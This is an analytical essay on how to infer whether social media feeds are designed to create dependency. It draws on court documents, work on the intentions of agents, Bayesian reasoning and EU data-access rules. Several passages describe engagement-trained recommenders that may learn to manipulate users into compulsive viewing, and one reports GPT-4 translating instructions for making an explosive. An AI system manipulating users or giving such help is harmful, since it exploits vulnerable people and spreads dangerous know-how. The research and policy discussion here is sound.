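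*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary on Meta v. Bonta by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that an algorithm which merely surfaces users' posts is unlikely to count as protected speech but should still have immunity under Section 230. If that is right, the recommender could be the hardest part of a platform to sue over, even though it decides what people see.

The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, also quoted by Calvert, objects that every medium tries to keep its audience. Novels and television series use cliffhangers, and nobody sues over them. This is a good reply to the claim that trying to hold people's attention is wrong in itself. It doesn't answer the narrower charge that a company learned some of its users couldn't stop and then rejected a remedy, because novelists have no records of which readers are trying to stop.

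Causation is a more serious problem. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board noted that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which can make mental illness more likely, and that most children who use social media have no severe problems. Kuhl agreed with Google that the causes were "undeniably complex". The jurors had to decide what had happened to one person. They could reasonably conclude that the apps contributed to her illness without knowing how often this happens, so their verdict can't be used to estimate how many people are dependent. An average effect close to zero wouldn't prove them wrong, since a few people may still suffer badly.

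The jurors also judged with hindsight, because they knew what had happened to K.G.M. before they considered whether the companies should have foreseen it. A worried message that seemed minor when someone wrote it can look like an obvious warning once a user has sued, particularly if her lawyers have picked it out of millions of pages.

K.G.M. was 20 at the time of the verdict, so she turned 13 in 2018 or early 2019. The Facebook intern's note about addiction is from 2017, and Zuckerberg received the survey results on problematic use in April 2019. Those documents provide little evidence of what Meta should have known when she first became attached to Instagram as a child. They are more relevant to how it ran the service during her teens, especially to decisions such as the one in 2021 not to test a default version of Take a Break, because by then managers had been reading about problematic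 use for at least two years.

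## Inferring design intent without access to the company

Jurors in Los Angeles could weigh internal documents because a court made the companies hand them over. Most other people who argue about design intent have only the feed itself, the company's public statements and whatever has leaked. They have to infer intent from what a system does, and a feed's behaviour is usually consistent with several possible intentions.

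### Different aims, the same feed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender that earns one point if the user watches and nothing otherwise. One of its inputs is whether the user prefers comedy or drama. The user will watch anything that matches this preference, but also anything addictive. Always matching the preference therefore earns the maximum score, and so does always showing addictive content. Watch time doesn't distinguish these two policies, and real videos aren't labelled as addictive.

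The same problem arises with companies. Suppose three companies run similar apps, but one wants satisfied users, one wants advertising revenue, and one wants users who can't stop using the app.

| Situation | Wants satisfied users | Wants revenue | Wants dependent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cookery fan opens the app at 8 p.m. | Cookery videos | Cookery videos | Cookery videos |
| Someone finishes part one of a gripping series | Part two | Part two | Part two |
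| Someone who planned to stop at midnight is still watching at 1 a.m. | A suggestion to stop | Another video | Another video |
| A test finds that a change leaves more users unable to stop but earns nothing extra | Reject the change | No reason to launch | Launch the change |

The feeds of a company that wants satisfied users, one that wants revenue and one that wants dependent users look alike for most of the evening. Even the third company has to entertain people, because nobody becomes dependent on an app they delete on the first day. The 1 a.m. case distinguishes the first company from the other two, but only the response to the test result distinguishes the company that wants revenue from the one that wants dependency. Companies decide on that response internally, so users can't observe it by scrolling.

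There may also be no single intention to find. Suppose one team makes alerts more tempting, another shortens the pause before the next video, and another trains the ranking on return visits. Each change slightly raises use in its own test, and together they keep a few people up until 2 a.m. Each team could truthfully say that nobody planned this. Managers would be less convincing if they said the same, because they gave all the teams the same usage goal and could see the total increase in use.

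The ranking model may also learn a habit-forming pattern that nobody chose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that a recommender trained on engagement could learn to steer people into long video series, because people who have already put hours into a series are reluctant to abandon it. The model could exploit this reluctance without any engineer knowing about it, using only records in which long series led to more watching.

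### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Some critics avoid the question of intent by quoting Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who coined the phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does" and repeated it in an address published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). He meant it as a starting point for studying how an organisation works without relying on its good intentions. The blog post *Systems* (2024) goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do". Under that assumption, if a feed makes people dependent, its makers designed it to do so.

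*Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes…*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, includes his good counterexample to the idea that a system's purpose is what it does. By that logic, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients. Likewise, if 5% of users became dependent on a feed, its purpose could be to make one user in 20 dependent or to leave the other 19 unharmed. Beer himself accepted that the observer supplies the purpose. He thought a car company's slow system for moving spare parts between garages might exist to save money on stock, but to a customer without a working car it was a system for not supplying parts.

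In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the title abbreviates Beer's phrase), Alexander adds the example of New York's buses, which carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide. He compares them with an imaginary department that exists to emit carbon dioxide and incidentally lets people travel along its pipes. Anyone who treats every effect as a purpose cannot explain how the two differ. The dispute over feeds is about whether users' dependence is more like the buses' emissions, which are a side effect, or the department's, which are its purpose.

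A weaker version of Beer's phrase is more useful. If a system keeps missing its official goal and nobody changes it, the people in charge may care less about that goal than about something else the system achieves. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering but objects to treating it as the only explanation, since some problems are hard. A screen-time tool that barely changes screen time may exist mainly to reassure parents, or its designers may not know how to help people stop. The company's next step would help distinguish these explanations, since a team that wanted the tool to work would presumably try another version.

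### What if the outcome were certain anyway?

Ward and colleagues offer a more exact test. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if a different action would suit them just as well were that outcome guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

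The test's answer is less obvious for a company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compulsive feed earns $10 per user a month and a restrained feed earns $7. Suppose also that users of the restrained feed were certain to become just as dependent. Whether the company would be happy with the restrained feed depends on where the extra $3 comes from.

If the extra $3 comes from visits by people who can't stay away, the restrained feed would now earn $10 too, and the company would have no reason to prefer the compulsive one. By this definition, the company intended dependency, because that was how it made the extra money. If the $3 comes from contented users who like livelier videos, the restrained feed would still earn only $7, and dependency is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. If $2 comes from dependency and $1 from contented users, the definition counts both as intended, because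 both are needed to close the gap.

A company therefore can't clear itself just by saying it only wanted revenue. Ward and colleagues point out that a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. But the company's intent depends on where it believed the money came from. If it wrongly thought contented users accounted for all of the $3, it didn't intend dependency. A breakdown of revenue by how much control users feel they have would help show what the company had reason to believe.

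Ward and colleagues also describe a version of the test for observers who can't see an agent's beliefs. They fix the outcome and watch whether the agent changes its behaviour. Outsiders can rarely do that to a company, but changes in its business sometimes approximate this test. For example, if a platform started selling flat-price subscriptions without advertising and still worked hard to lengthen subscribers' sessions, advertising revenue couldn't be the reason, though a hope that they would renew could be.

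Changes in behaviour can also be misleading evidence of intent. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because it stopped helping once the user had nothing to learn. But it may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until it saw the name. A company that drops a feature after a lawsuit may likewise be responding to new publicity, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of why it built the feature.

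This definition is also narrower than design intent as used here. It covers outcomes that somebody wants, either for their own sake or as a means, but not side effects that somebody foresees and accepts, which lawyers may treat as indirect intent. Design intent includes those side effects, such as the destruction of Alice's car, which Bob knowingly accepted but didn't intend under this definition.

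### Manipulation that no human intended

Carroll and colleagues consider whether software could manipulate people when nobody meant it to. They organise the question around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if training rewards it. For example, training a system to increase return visits could reward it for encouraging habits that bring people back. But the system may never show the behaviour, perhaps because it has too little data.

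Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it behaves as if it were planning how to reach its objective, which doesn't require it to have a mind. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to keep its influence over people. For example, if engineers removed cliffhanger series from a feed and the recommender found another way to keep the same struggling users up late, the effect would probably not be an accident. But an outcome can raise the reward without being intended. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a user falls asleep with the app running, and the recommender receives the maximum reward. The recommender didn't intend this, because the user would have been counted as watching whatever it showed.

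Covertness is easier to establish than harm, because few users know what their feed learns from them, while establishing harm requires someone to decide which changes in a person are bad. With dependency, users who want to cut down have largely made that judgment themselves.

There is some evidence that recommenders learn patterns their makers don't want. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts. They add that ranking is probably not the whole explanation, because people also make and share such posts for their own reasons.

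If a recommender learned by itself to create dependency, its makers wouldn't have intended that result, but they could still be at fault. Carroll and colleagues say designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems. They also cite Marcia Baron's argument that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that rewards return visits for years without checking why people return could fit that description.

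### Keeping a feature after learning of harm

The evidence of intent is stronger when a company knows about the harm and carries on. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* defends Beer's phrase on this ground, arguing that continuing a system with known outcomes means tacitly accepting them. That seems right, but a company can accept an outcome without wanting it, just as the people who run New York's buses know that the buses emit carbon dioxide but don't run them for that purpose.

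When a company keeps a design despite evidence of harm, what this shows about its intent depends on how strong the evidence was and what alternatives the company had. Keeping the design is hardest to defend when managers rejected a cheap remedy.

It is hard to judge whether a remedy for dependency is cheap for the company, because nearly every such remedy reduces use. Suppose 1% of users are struggling, they use the app as much as everyone else, and a remedy helps them cut their time by 30%. Total time on the app then falls by 0.3%. A company that blocks every change that measurably reduces time has ruled out most remedies that work, even if nobody there thinks of the rule that way. A fair judgment of a decision to block a remedy therefore depends on how much of the lost time people had wanted to spend.

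### How far the evidence should move a belief

A piece of evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The following probabilities are invented. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that a company aims at dependency and that it is pursuing ordinary growth. They then learn that its feed team has a goal for time spent. A company aiming at dependency would very probably have such a goal (90%), but so would an ordinary growing company (80%). With even starting odds, Bayes' rule for updating a probability gives:

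Chance that dependency is the aim = 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53%

The goal has hardly changed anything. Suppose the person had instead learned that the company launched a change after a test showed more compulsive use and no gain in satisfaction. A company aiming at dependency might do that 40% of the time. An ordinary company might do it 5% of the time, perhaps because a manager distrusted the test. The result is now:

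Chance that dependency is the aim = 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%

Under both explanations, the company is more likely to reject the change than launch it, but a launch is eight times as likely if the company wanted dependency. Rejecting the change would be weaker evidence in the company's favour, since a company that wanted dependency might still reject it 60% of the time for other reasons.

| What the person learns | Belief after starting at 50% | Belief after starting at 10% |
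|---|---|---|
| The team has a time-spent goal | 53% | 11% |
| The company launched the change after the bad test | 89% | 47% |
| The company rejected the change after the bad test | 39% | 7% |

People who start with different estimates can therefore read the same evidence correctly and still disagree. More weak evidence helps only if each item is independent. Ten independent facts as weak as the time-spent goal would raise someone's estimate from 50% to about 76%, but ten memos about that same goal count as closer to one fact than ten. An alarming message that lawyers picked out of millions of pages is also weaker evidence than one drawn at random.

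The 89% also depends on there being only two explanations. A company that doesn't want dependency but accepts it for revenue might launch the change 30% of the time. If all three explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities after the launch would be 53% for aiming at dependency, 40% for accepting it and 7% for ordinary growth. The launch makes ordinary growth unlikely, but it does little to show whether the company wants dependency or only accepts it.

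### Which disclosures would help most

The most useful disclosures would be those likely to differ between a company aiming at dependency and an ordinary company. Four kinds stand out, though they aren't equally useful.

| Disclosure | What outsiders would learn | Value as evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Score weights | How the ranking trades minutes against survey answers | Fairly low, unless the weights change after a warning |
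| Launch metrics | What a change has to improve before release | Moderate |
| Rejected changes | Which benefits to users the company gave up, and for how much usage | High |
| Long-term holdout results | Whether users gained or lost control over months | High for the effect, and for what the company knew afterwards |

*Better Feeds*, the Georgetown report by Moehring and colleagues, proposes rules that would cover part of this list. Platforms would publish every input to the ranking score, along with the quartile of each input's weight (roughly, whether it is in the top quarter of the weights, the next quarter and so on). The report does not require exact weights because they are hard to interpret and companies might call them trade secrets. But quartiles can hide differences that change the ranking. In the example with videos A and B, survey weights of 1.2 and 1.5 could fall into the same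 quartile, although A ranks first with one and B with the other.

Platforms would also publish the metrics they use to judge the teams that build their feeds. Moehring and colleagues found no such metrics in platforms' Article 27 disclosures as of March 2025. They write that a team judged only on engagement, period after period, should cause alarm. As the time-spent example shows, judging a team this way would be weak evidence that the company aims to create dependency, but a good reason to ask what else it measures. Auditors would need to check the published metrics, because a company could easily publish one set and use another.

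For the holdouts, a platform would freeze the feed of a new group of users each year and compare them with everyone else for at least 12 months. It would report how many people in each group still used the platform daily, what they said in surveys, and some measures of harm or benefit. Changes meant purely to prevent immediate harm could still reach the frozen group. An auditor would check that the company hadn't let the frozen feed get worse, which would make the new one look better by comparison. The method is practical, since Meta has published results from a long holdout without advertisements, and Twitter from one without personalised feeds.

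A yearly holdout would detect only what the latest changes added, not any dependency the feed had created before the year began, so here too new users would make better subjects. The surveys could include a question that Carroll and colleagues suggest for Meta: "how much time would you want to spend next month on Facebook?"

The Georgetown proposals also don't require companies to disclose individual product changes, which they may want to keep private for competitive reasons. Published holdout results could show that a year of changes had made users worse off and that the company knew it by a certain date, but not whether managers had turned down a better option.

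Some useful evidence doesn't require platform data. Moehring and colleagues point out that regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people regularly about their experiences online. The regulators could add questions about regret and loss of control on each service. The answers wouldn't reveal anyone's intentions, but once a regulator had published evidence of a problem, a company would find it harder to claim that it had never heard of it.

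### What Europe's rules have produced so far

The Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms publish risk assessments and independent audits each year. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution that these documents measure companies against the risks listed in the law and don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

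*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows how little a reader can learn about the recommender from TikTok's 2025 report. TikTok describes models that break up runs of similar videos but doesn't say how much repetition they allow. It gives little information on whether such runs kept people watching longer, and it measures its user tools by how many people adopt them instead of by their effect. It also gives all "online engagement risks" a single rating, medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, so readers can't tell how much risk it attributes to the recommender.

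Article 40 of the same law could give researchers much better evidence. One part covers public data, and the other, open since late October 2025, lets approved researchers request data that isn't public. This could include exposure logs, which record what people saw, according to *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026), and internal documentation, according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute. *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026), by the law firm RPC, lists effects on mental health and risks to minors among the subjects researchers may investigate, so a study of dependency should be eligible.

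A national regulator vets each request for data and then sends it to the platform, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) says applicants must belong to a research institution, request only the data they need, and make their results available free of charge.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. It lists illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features as the main subjects, but not addictive design. A Commission official said in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained access. This route had therefore produced no evidence of what any company intended in almost seven months.

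An early rejection shows why the process is slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application for TikTok data on paid political content, submitted the day the portal opened. In February 2026 the Irish regulator, not TikTok, rejected it on five of seven grounds. Among other things, the team hadn't sufficiently justified the data they wanted, shown that they could keep it secure, or proved that they were eligible researchers, because they sent documents in the wrong language for that last requirement. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure, with help from their university's lawyers and security staff.

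Approved researchers may still not get the records that reveal most about intent. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data" and that platforms interpret it narrowly, as aggregated and predefined datasets. Under that interpretation, a table of test results might count as data, but a memo explaining why a manager ignored the results probably wouldn't.

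Meanwhile, researchers have lost older sources of data. X withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check whether new safety measures, such as those in Meta's American settlement, work. Independent checks would also help in judging intent, because a company that kept a safety measure after outsiders had shown it to be useless would need to explain why.

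### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, endanger users' privacy and help people manipulate the feed. These objections have some merit, but they apply more to some kinds of disclosure than to others.

Companies have reason to keep team metrics and rejected changes secret, because these could reveal what they plan to launch. Moehring and colleagues would let regulators grant exceptions for sensitive metrics. For rejected changes, it might be enough to delay disclosure by two years, since a competitor gains little from an old, abandoned experiment, or to disclose them only to a confidential auditor.

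Privacy matters most for exposure logs, because a record of everything a person watched could reveal an illness or sexual orientation even without their name. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that researchers may be unable to share such data with reviewers. But weights, launch metrics and holdout averages describe the company's choices or large groups of people, so companies could publish them without releasing anyone's viewing history.

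The risk of gaming comes mainly from disclosing a recommender's ranking weights. A creator who knows that copied links count heavily can ask viewers to copy links, but knowing that the company rejected a bedtime reminder last year wouldn't help anyone get more views.

A more serious difficulty is that companies may stop looking for harm if they have to publish what they find. Carroll and colleagues note that proof of manipulation would probably damage a company, which gives the company little reason to let anyone look for it. A law that requires a holdout every year reduces this problem, since a company can't avoid a bad result by skipping the test. The record of rejected changes would be harder to protect, because managers who expect to publish their reasons may stop writing them down.
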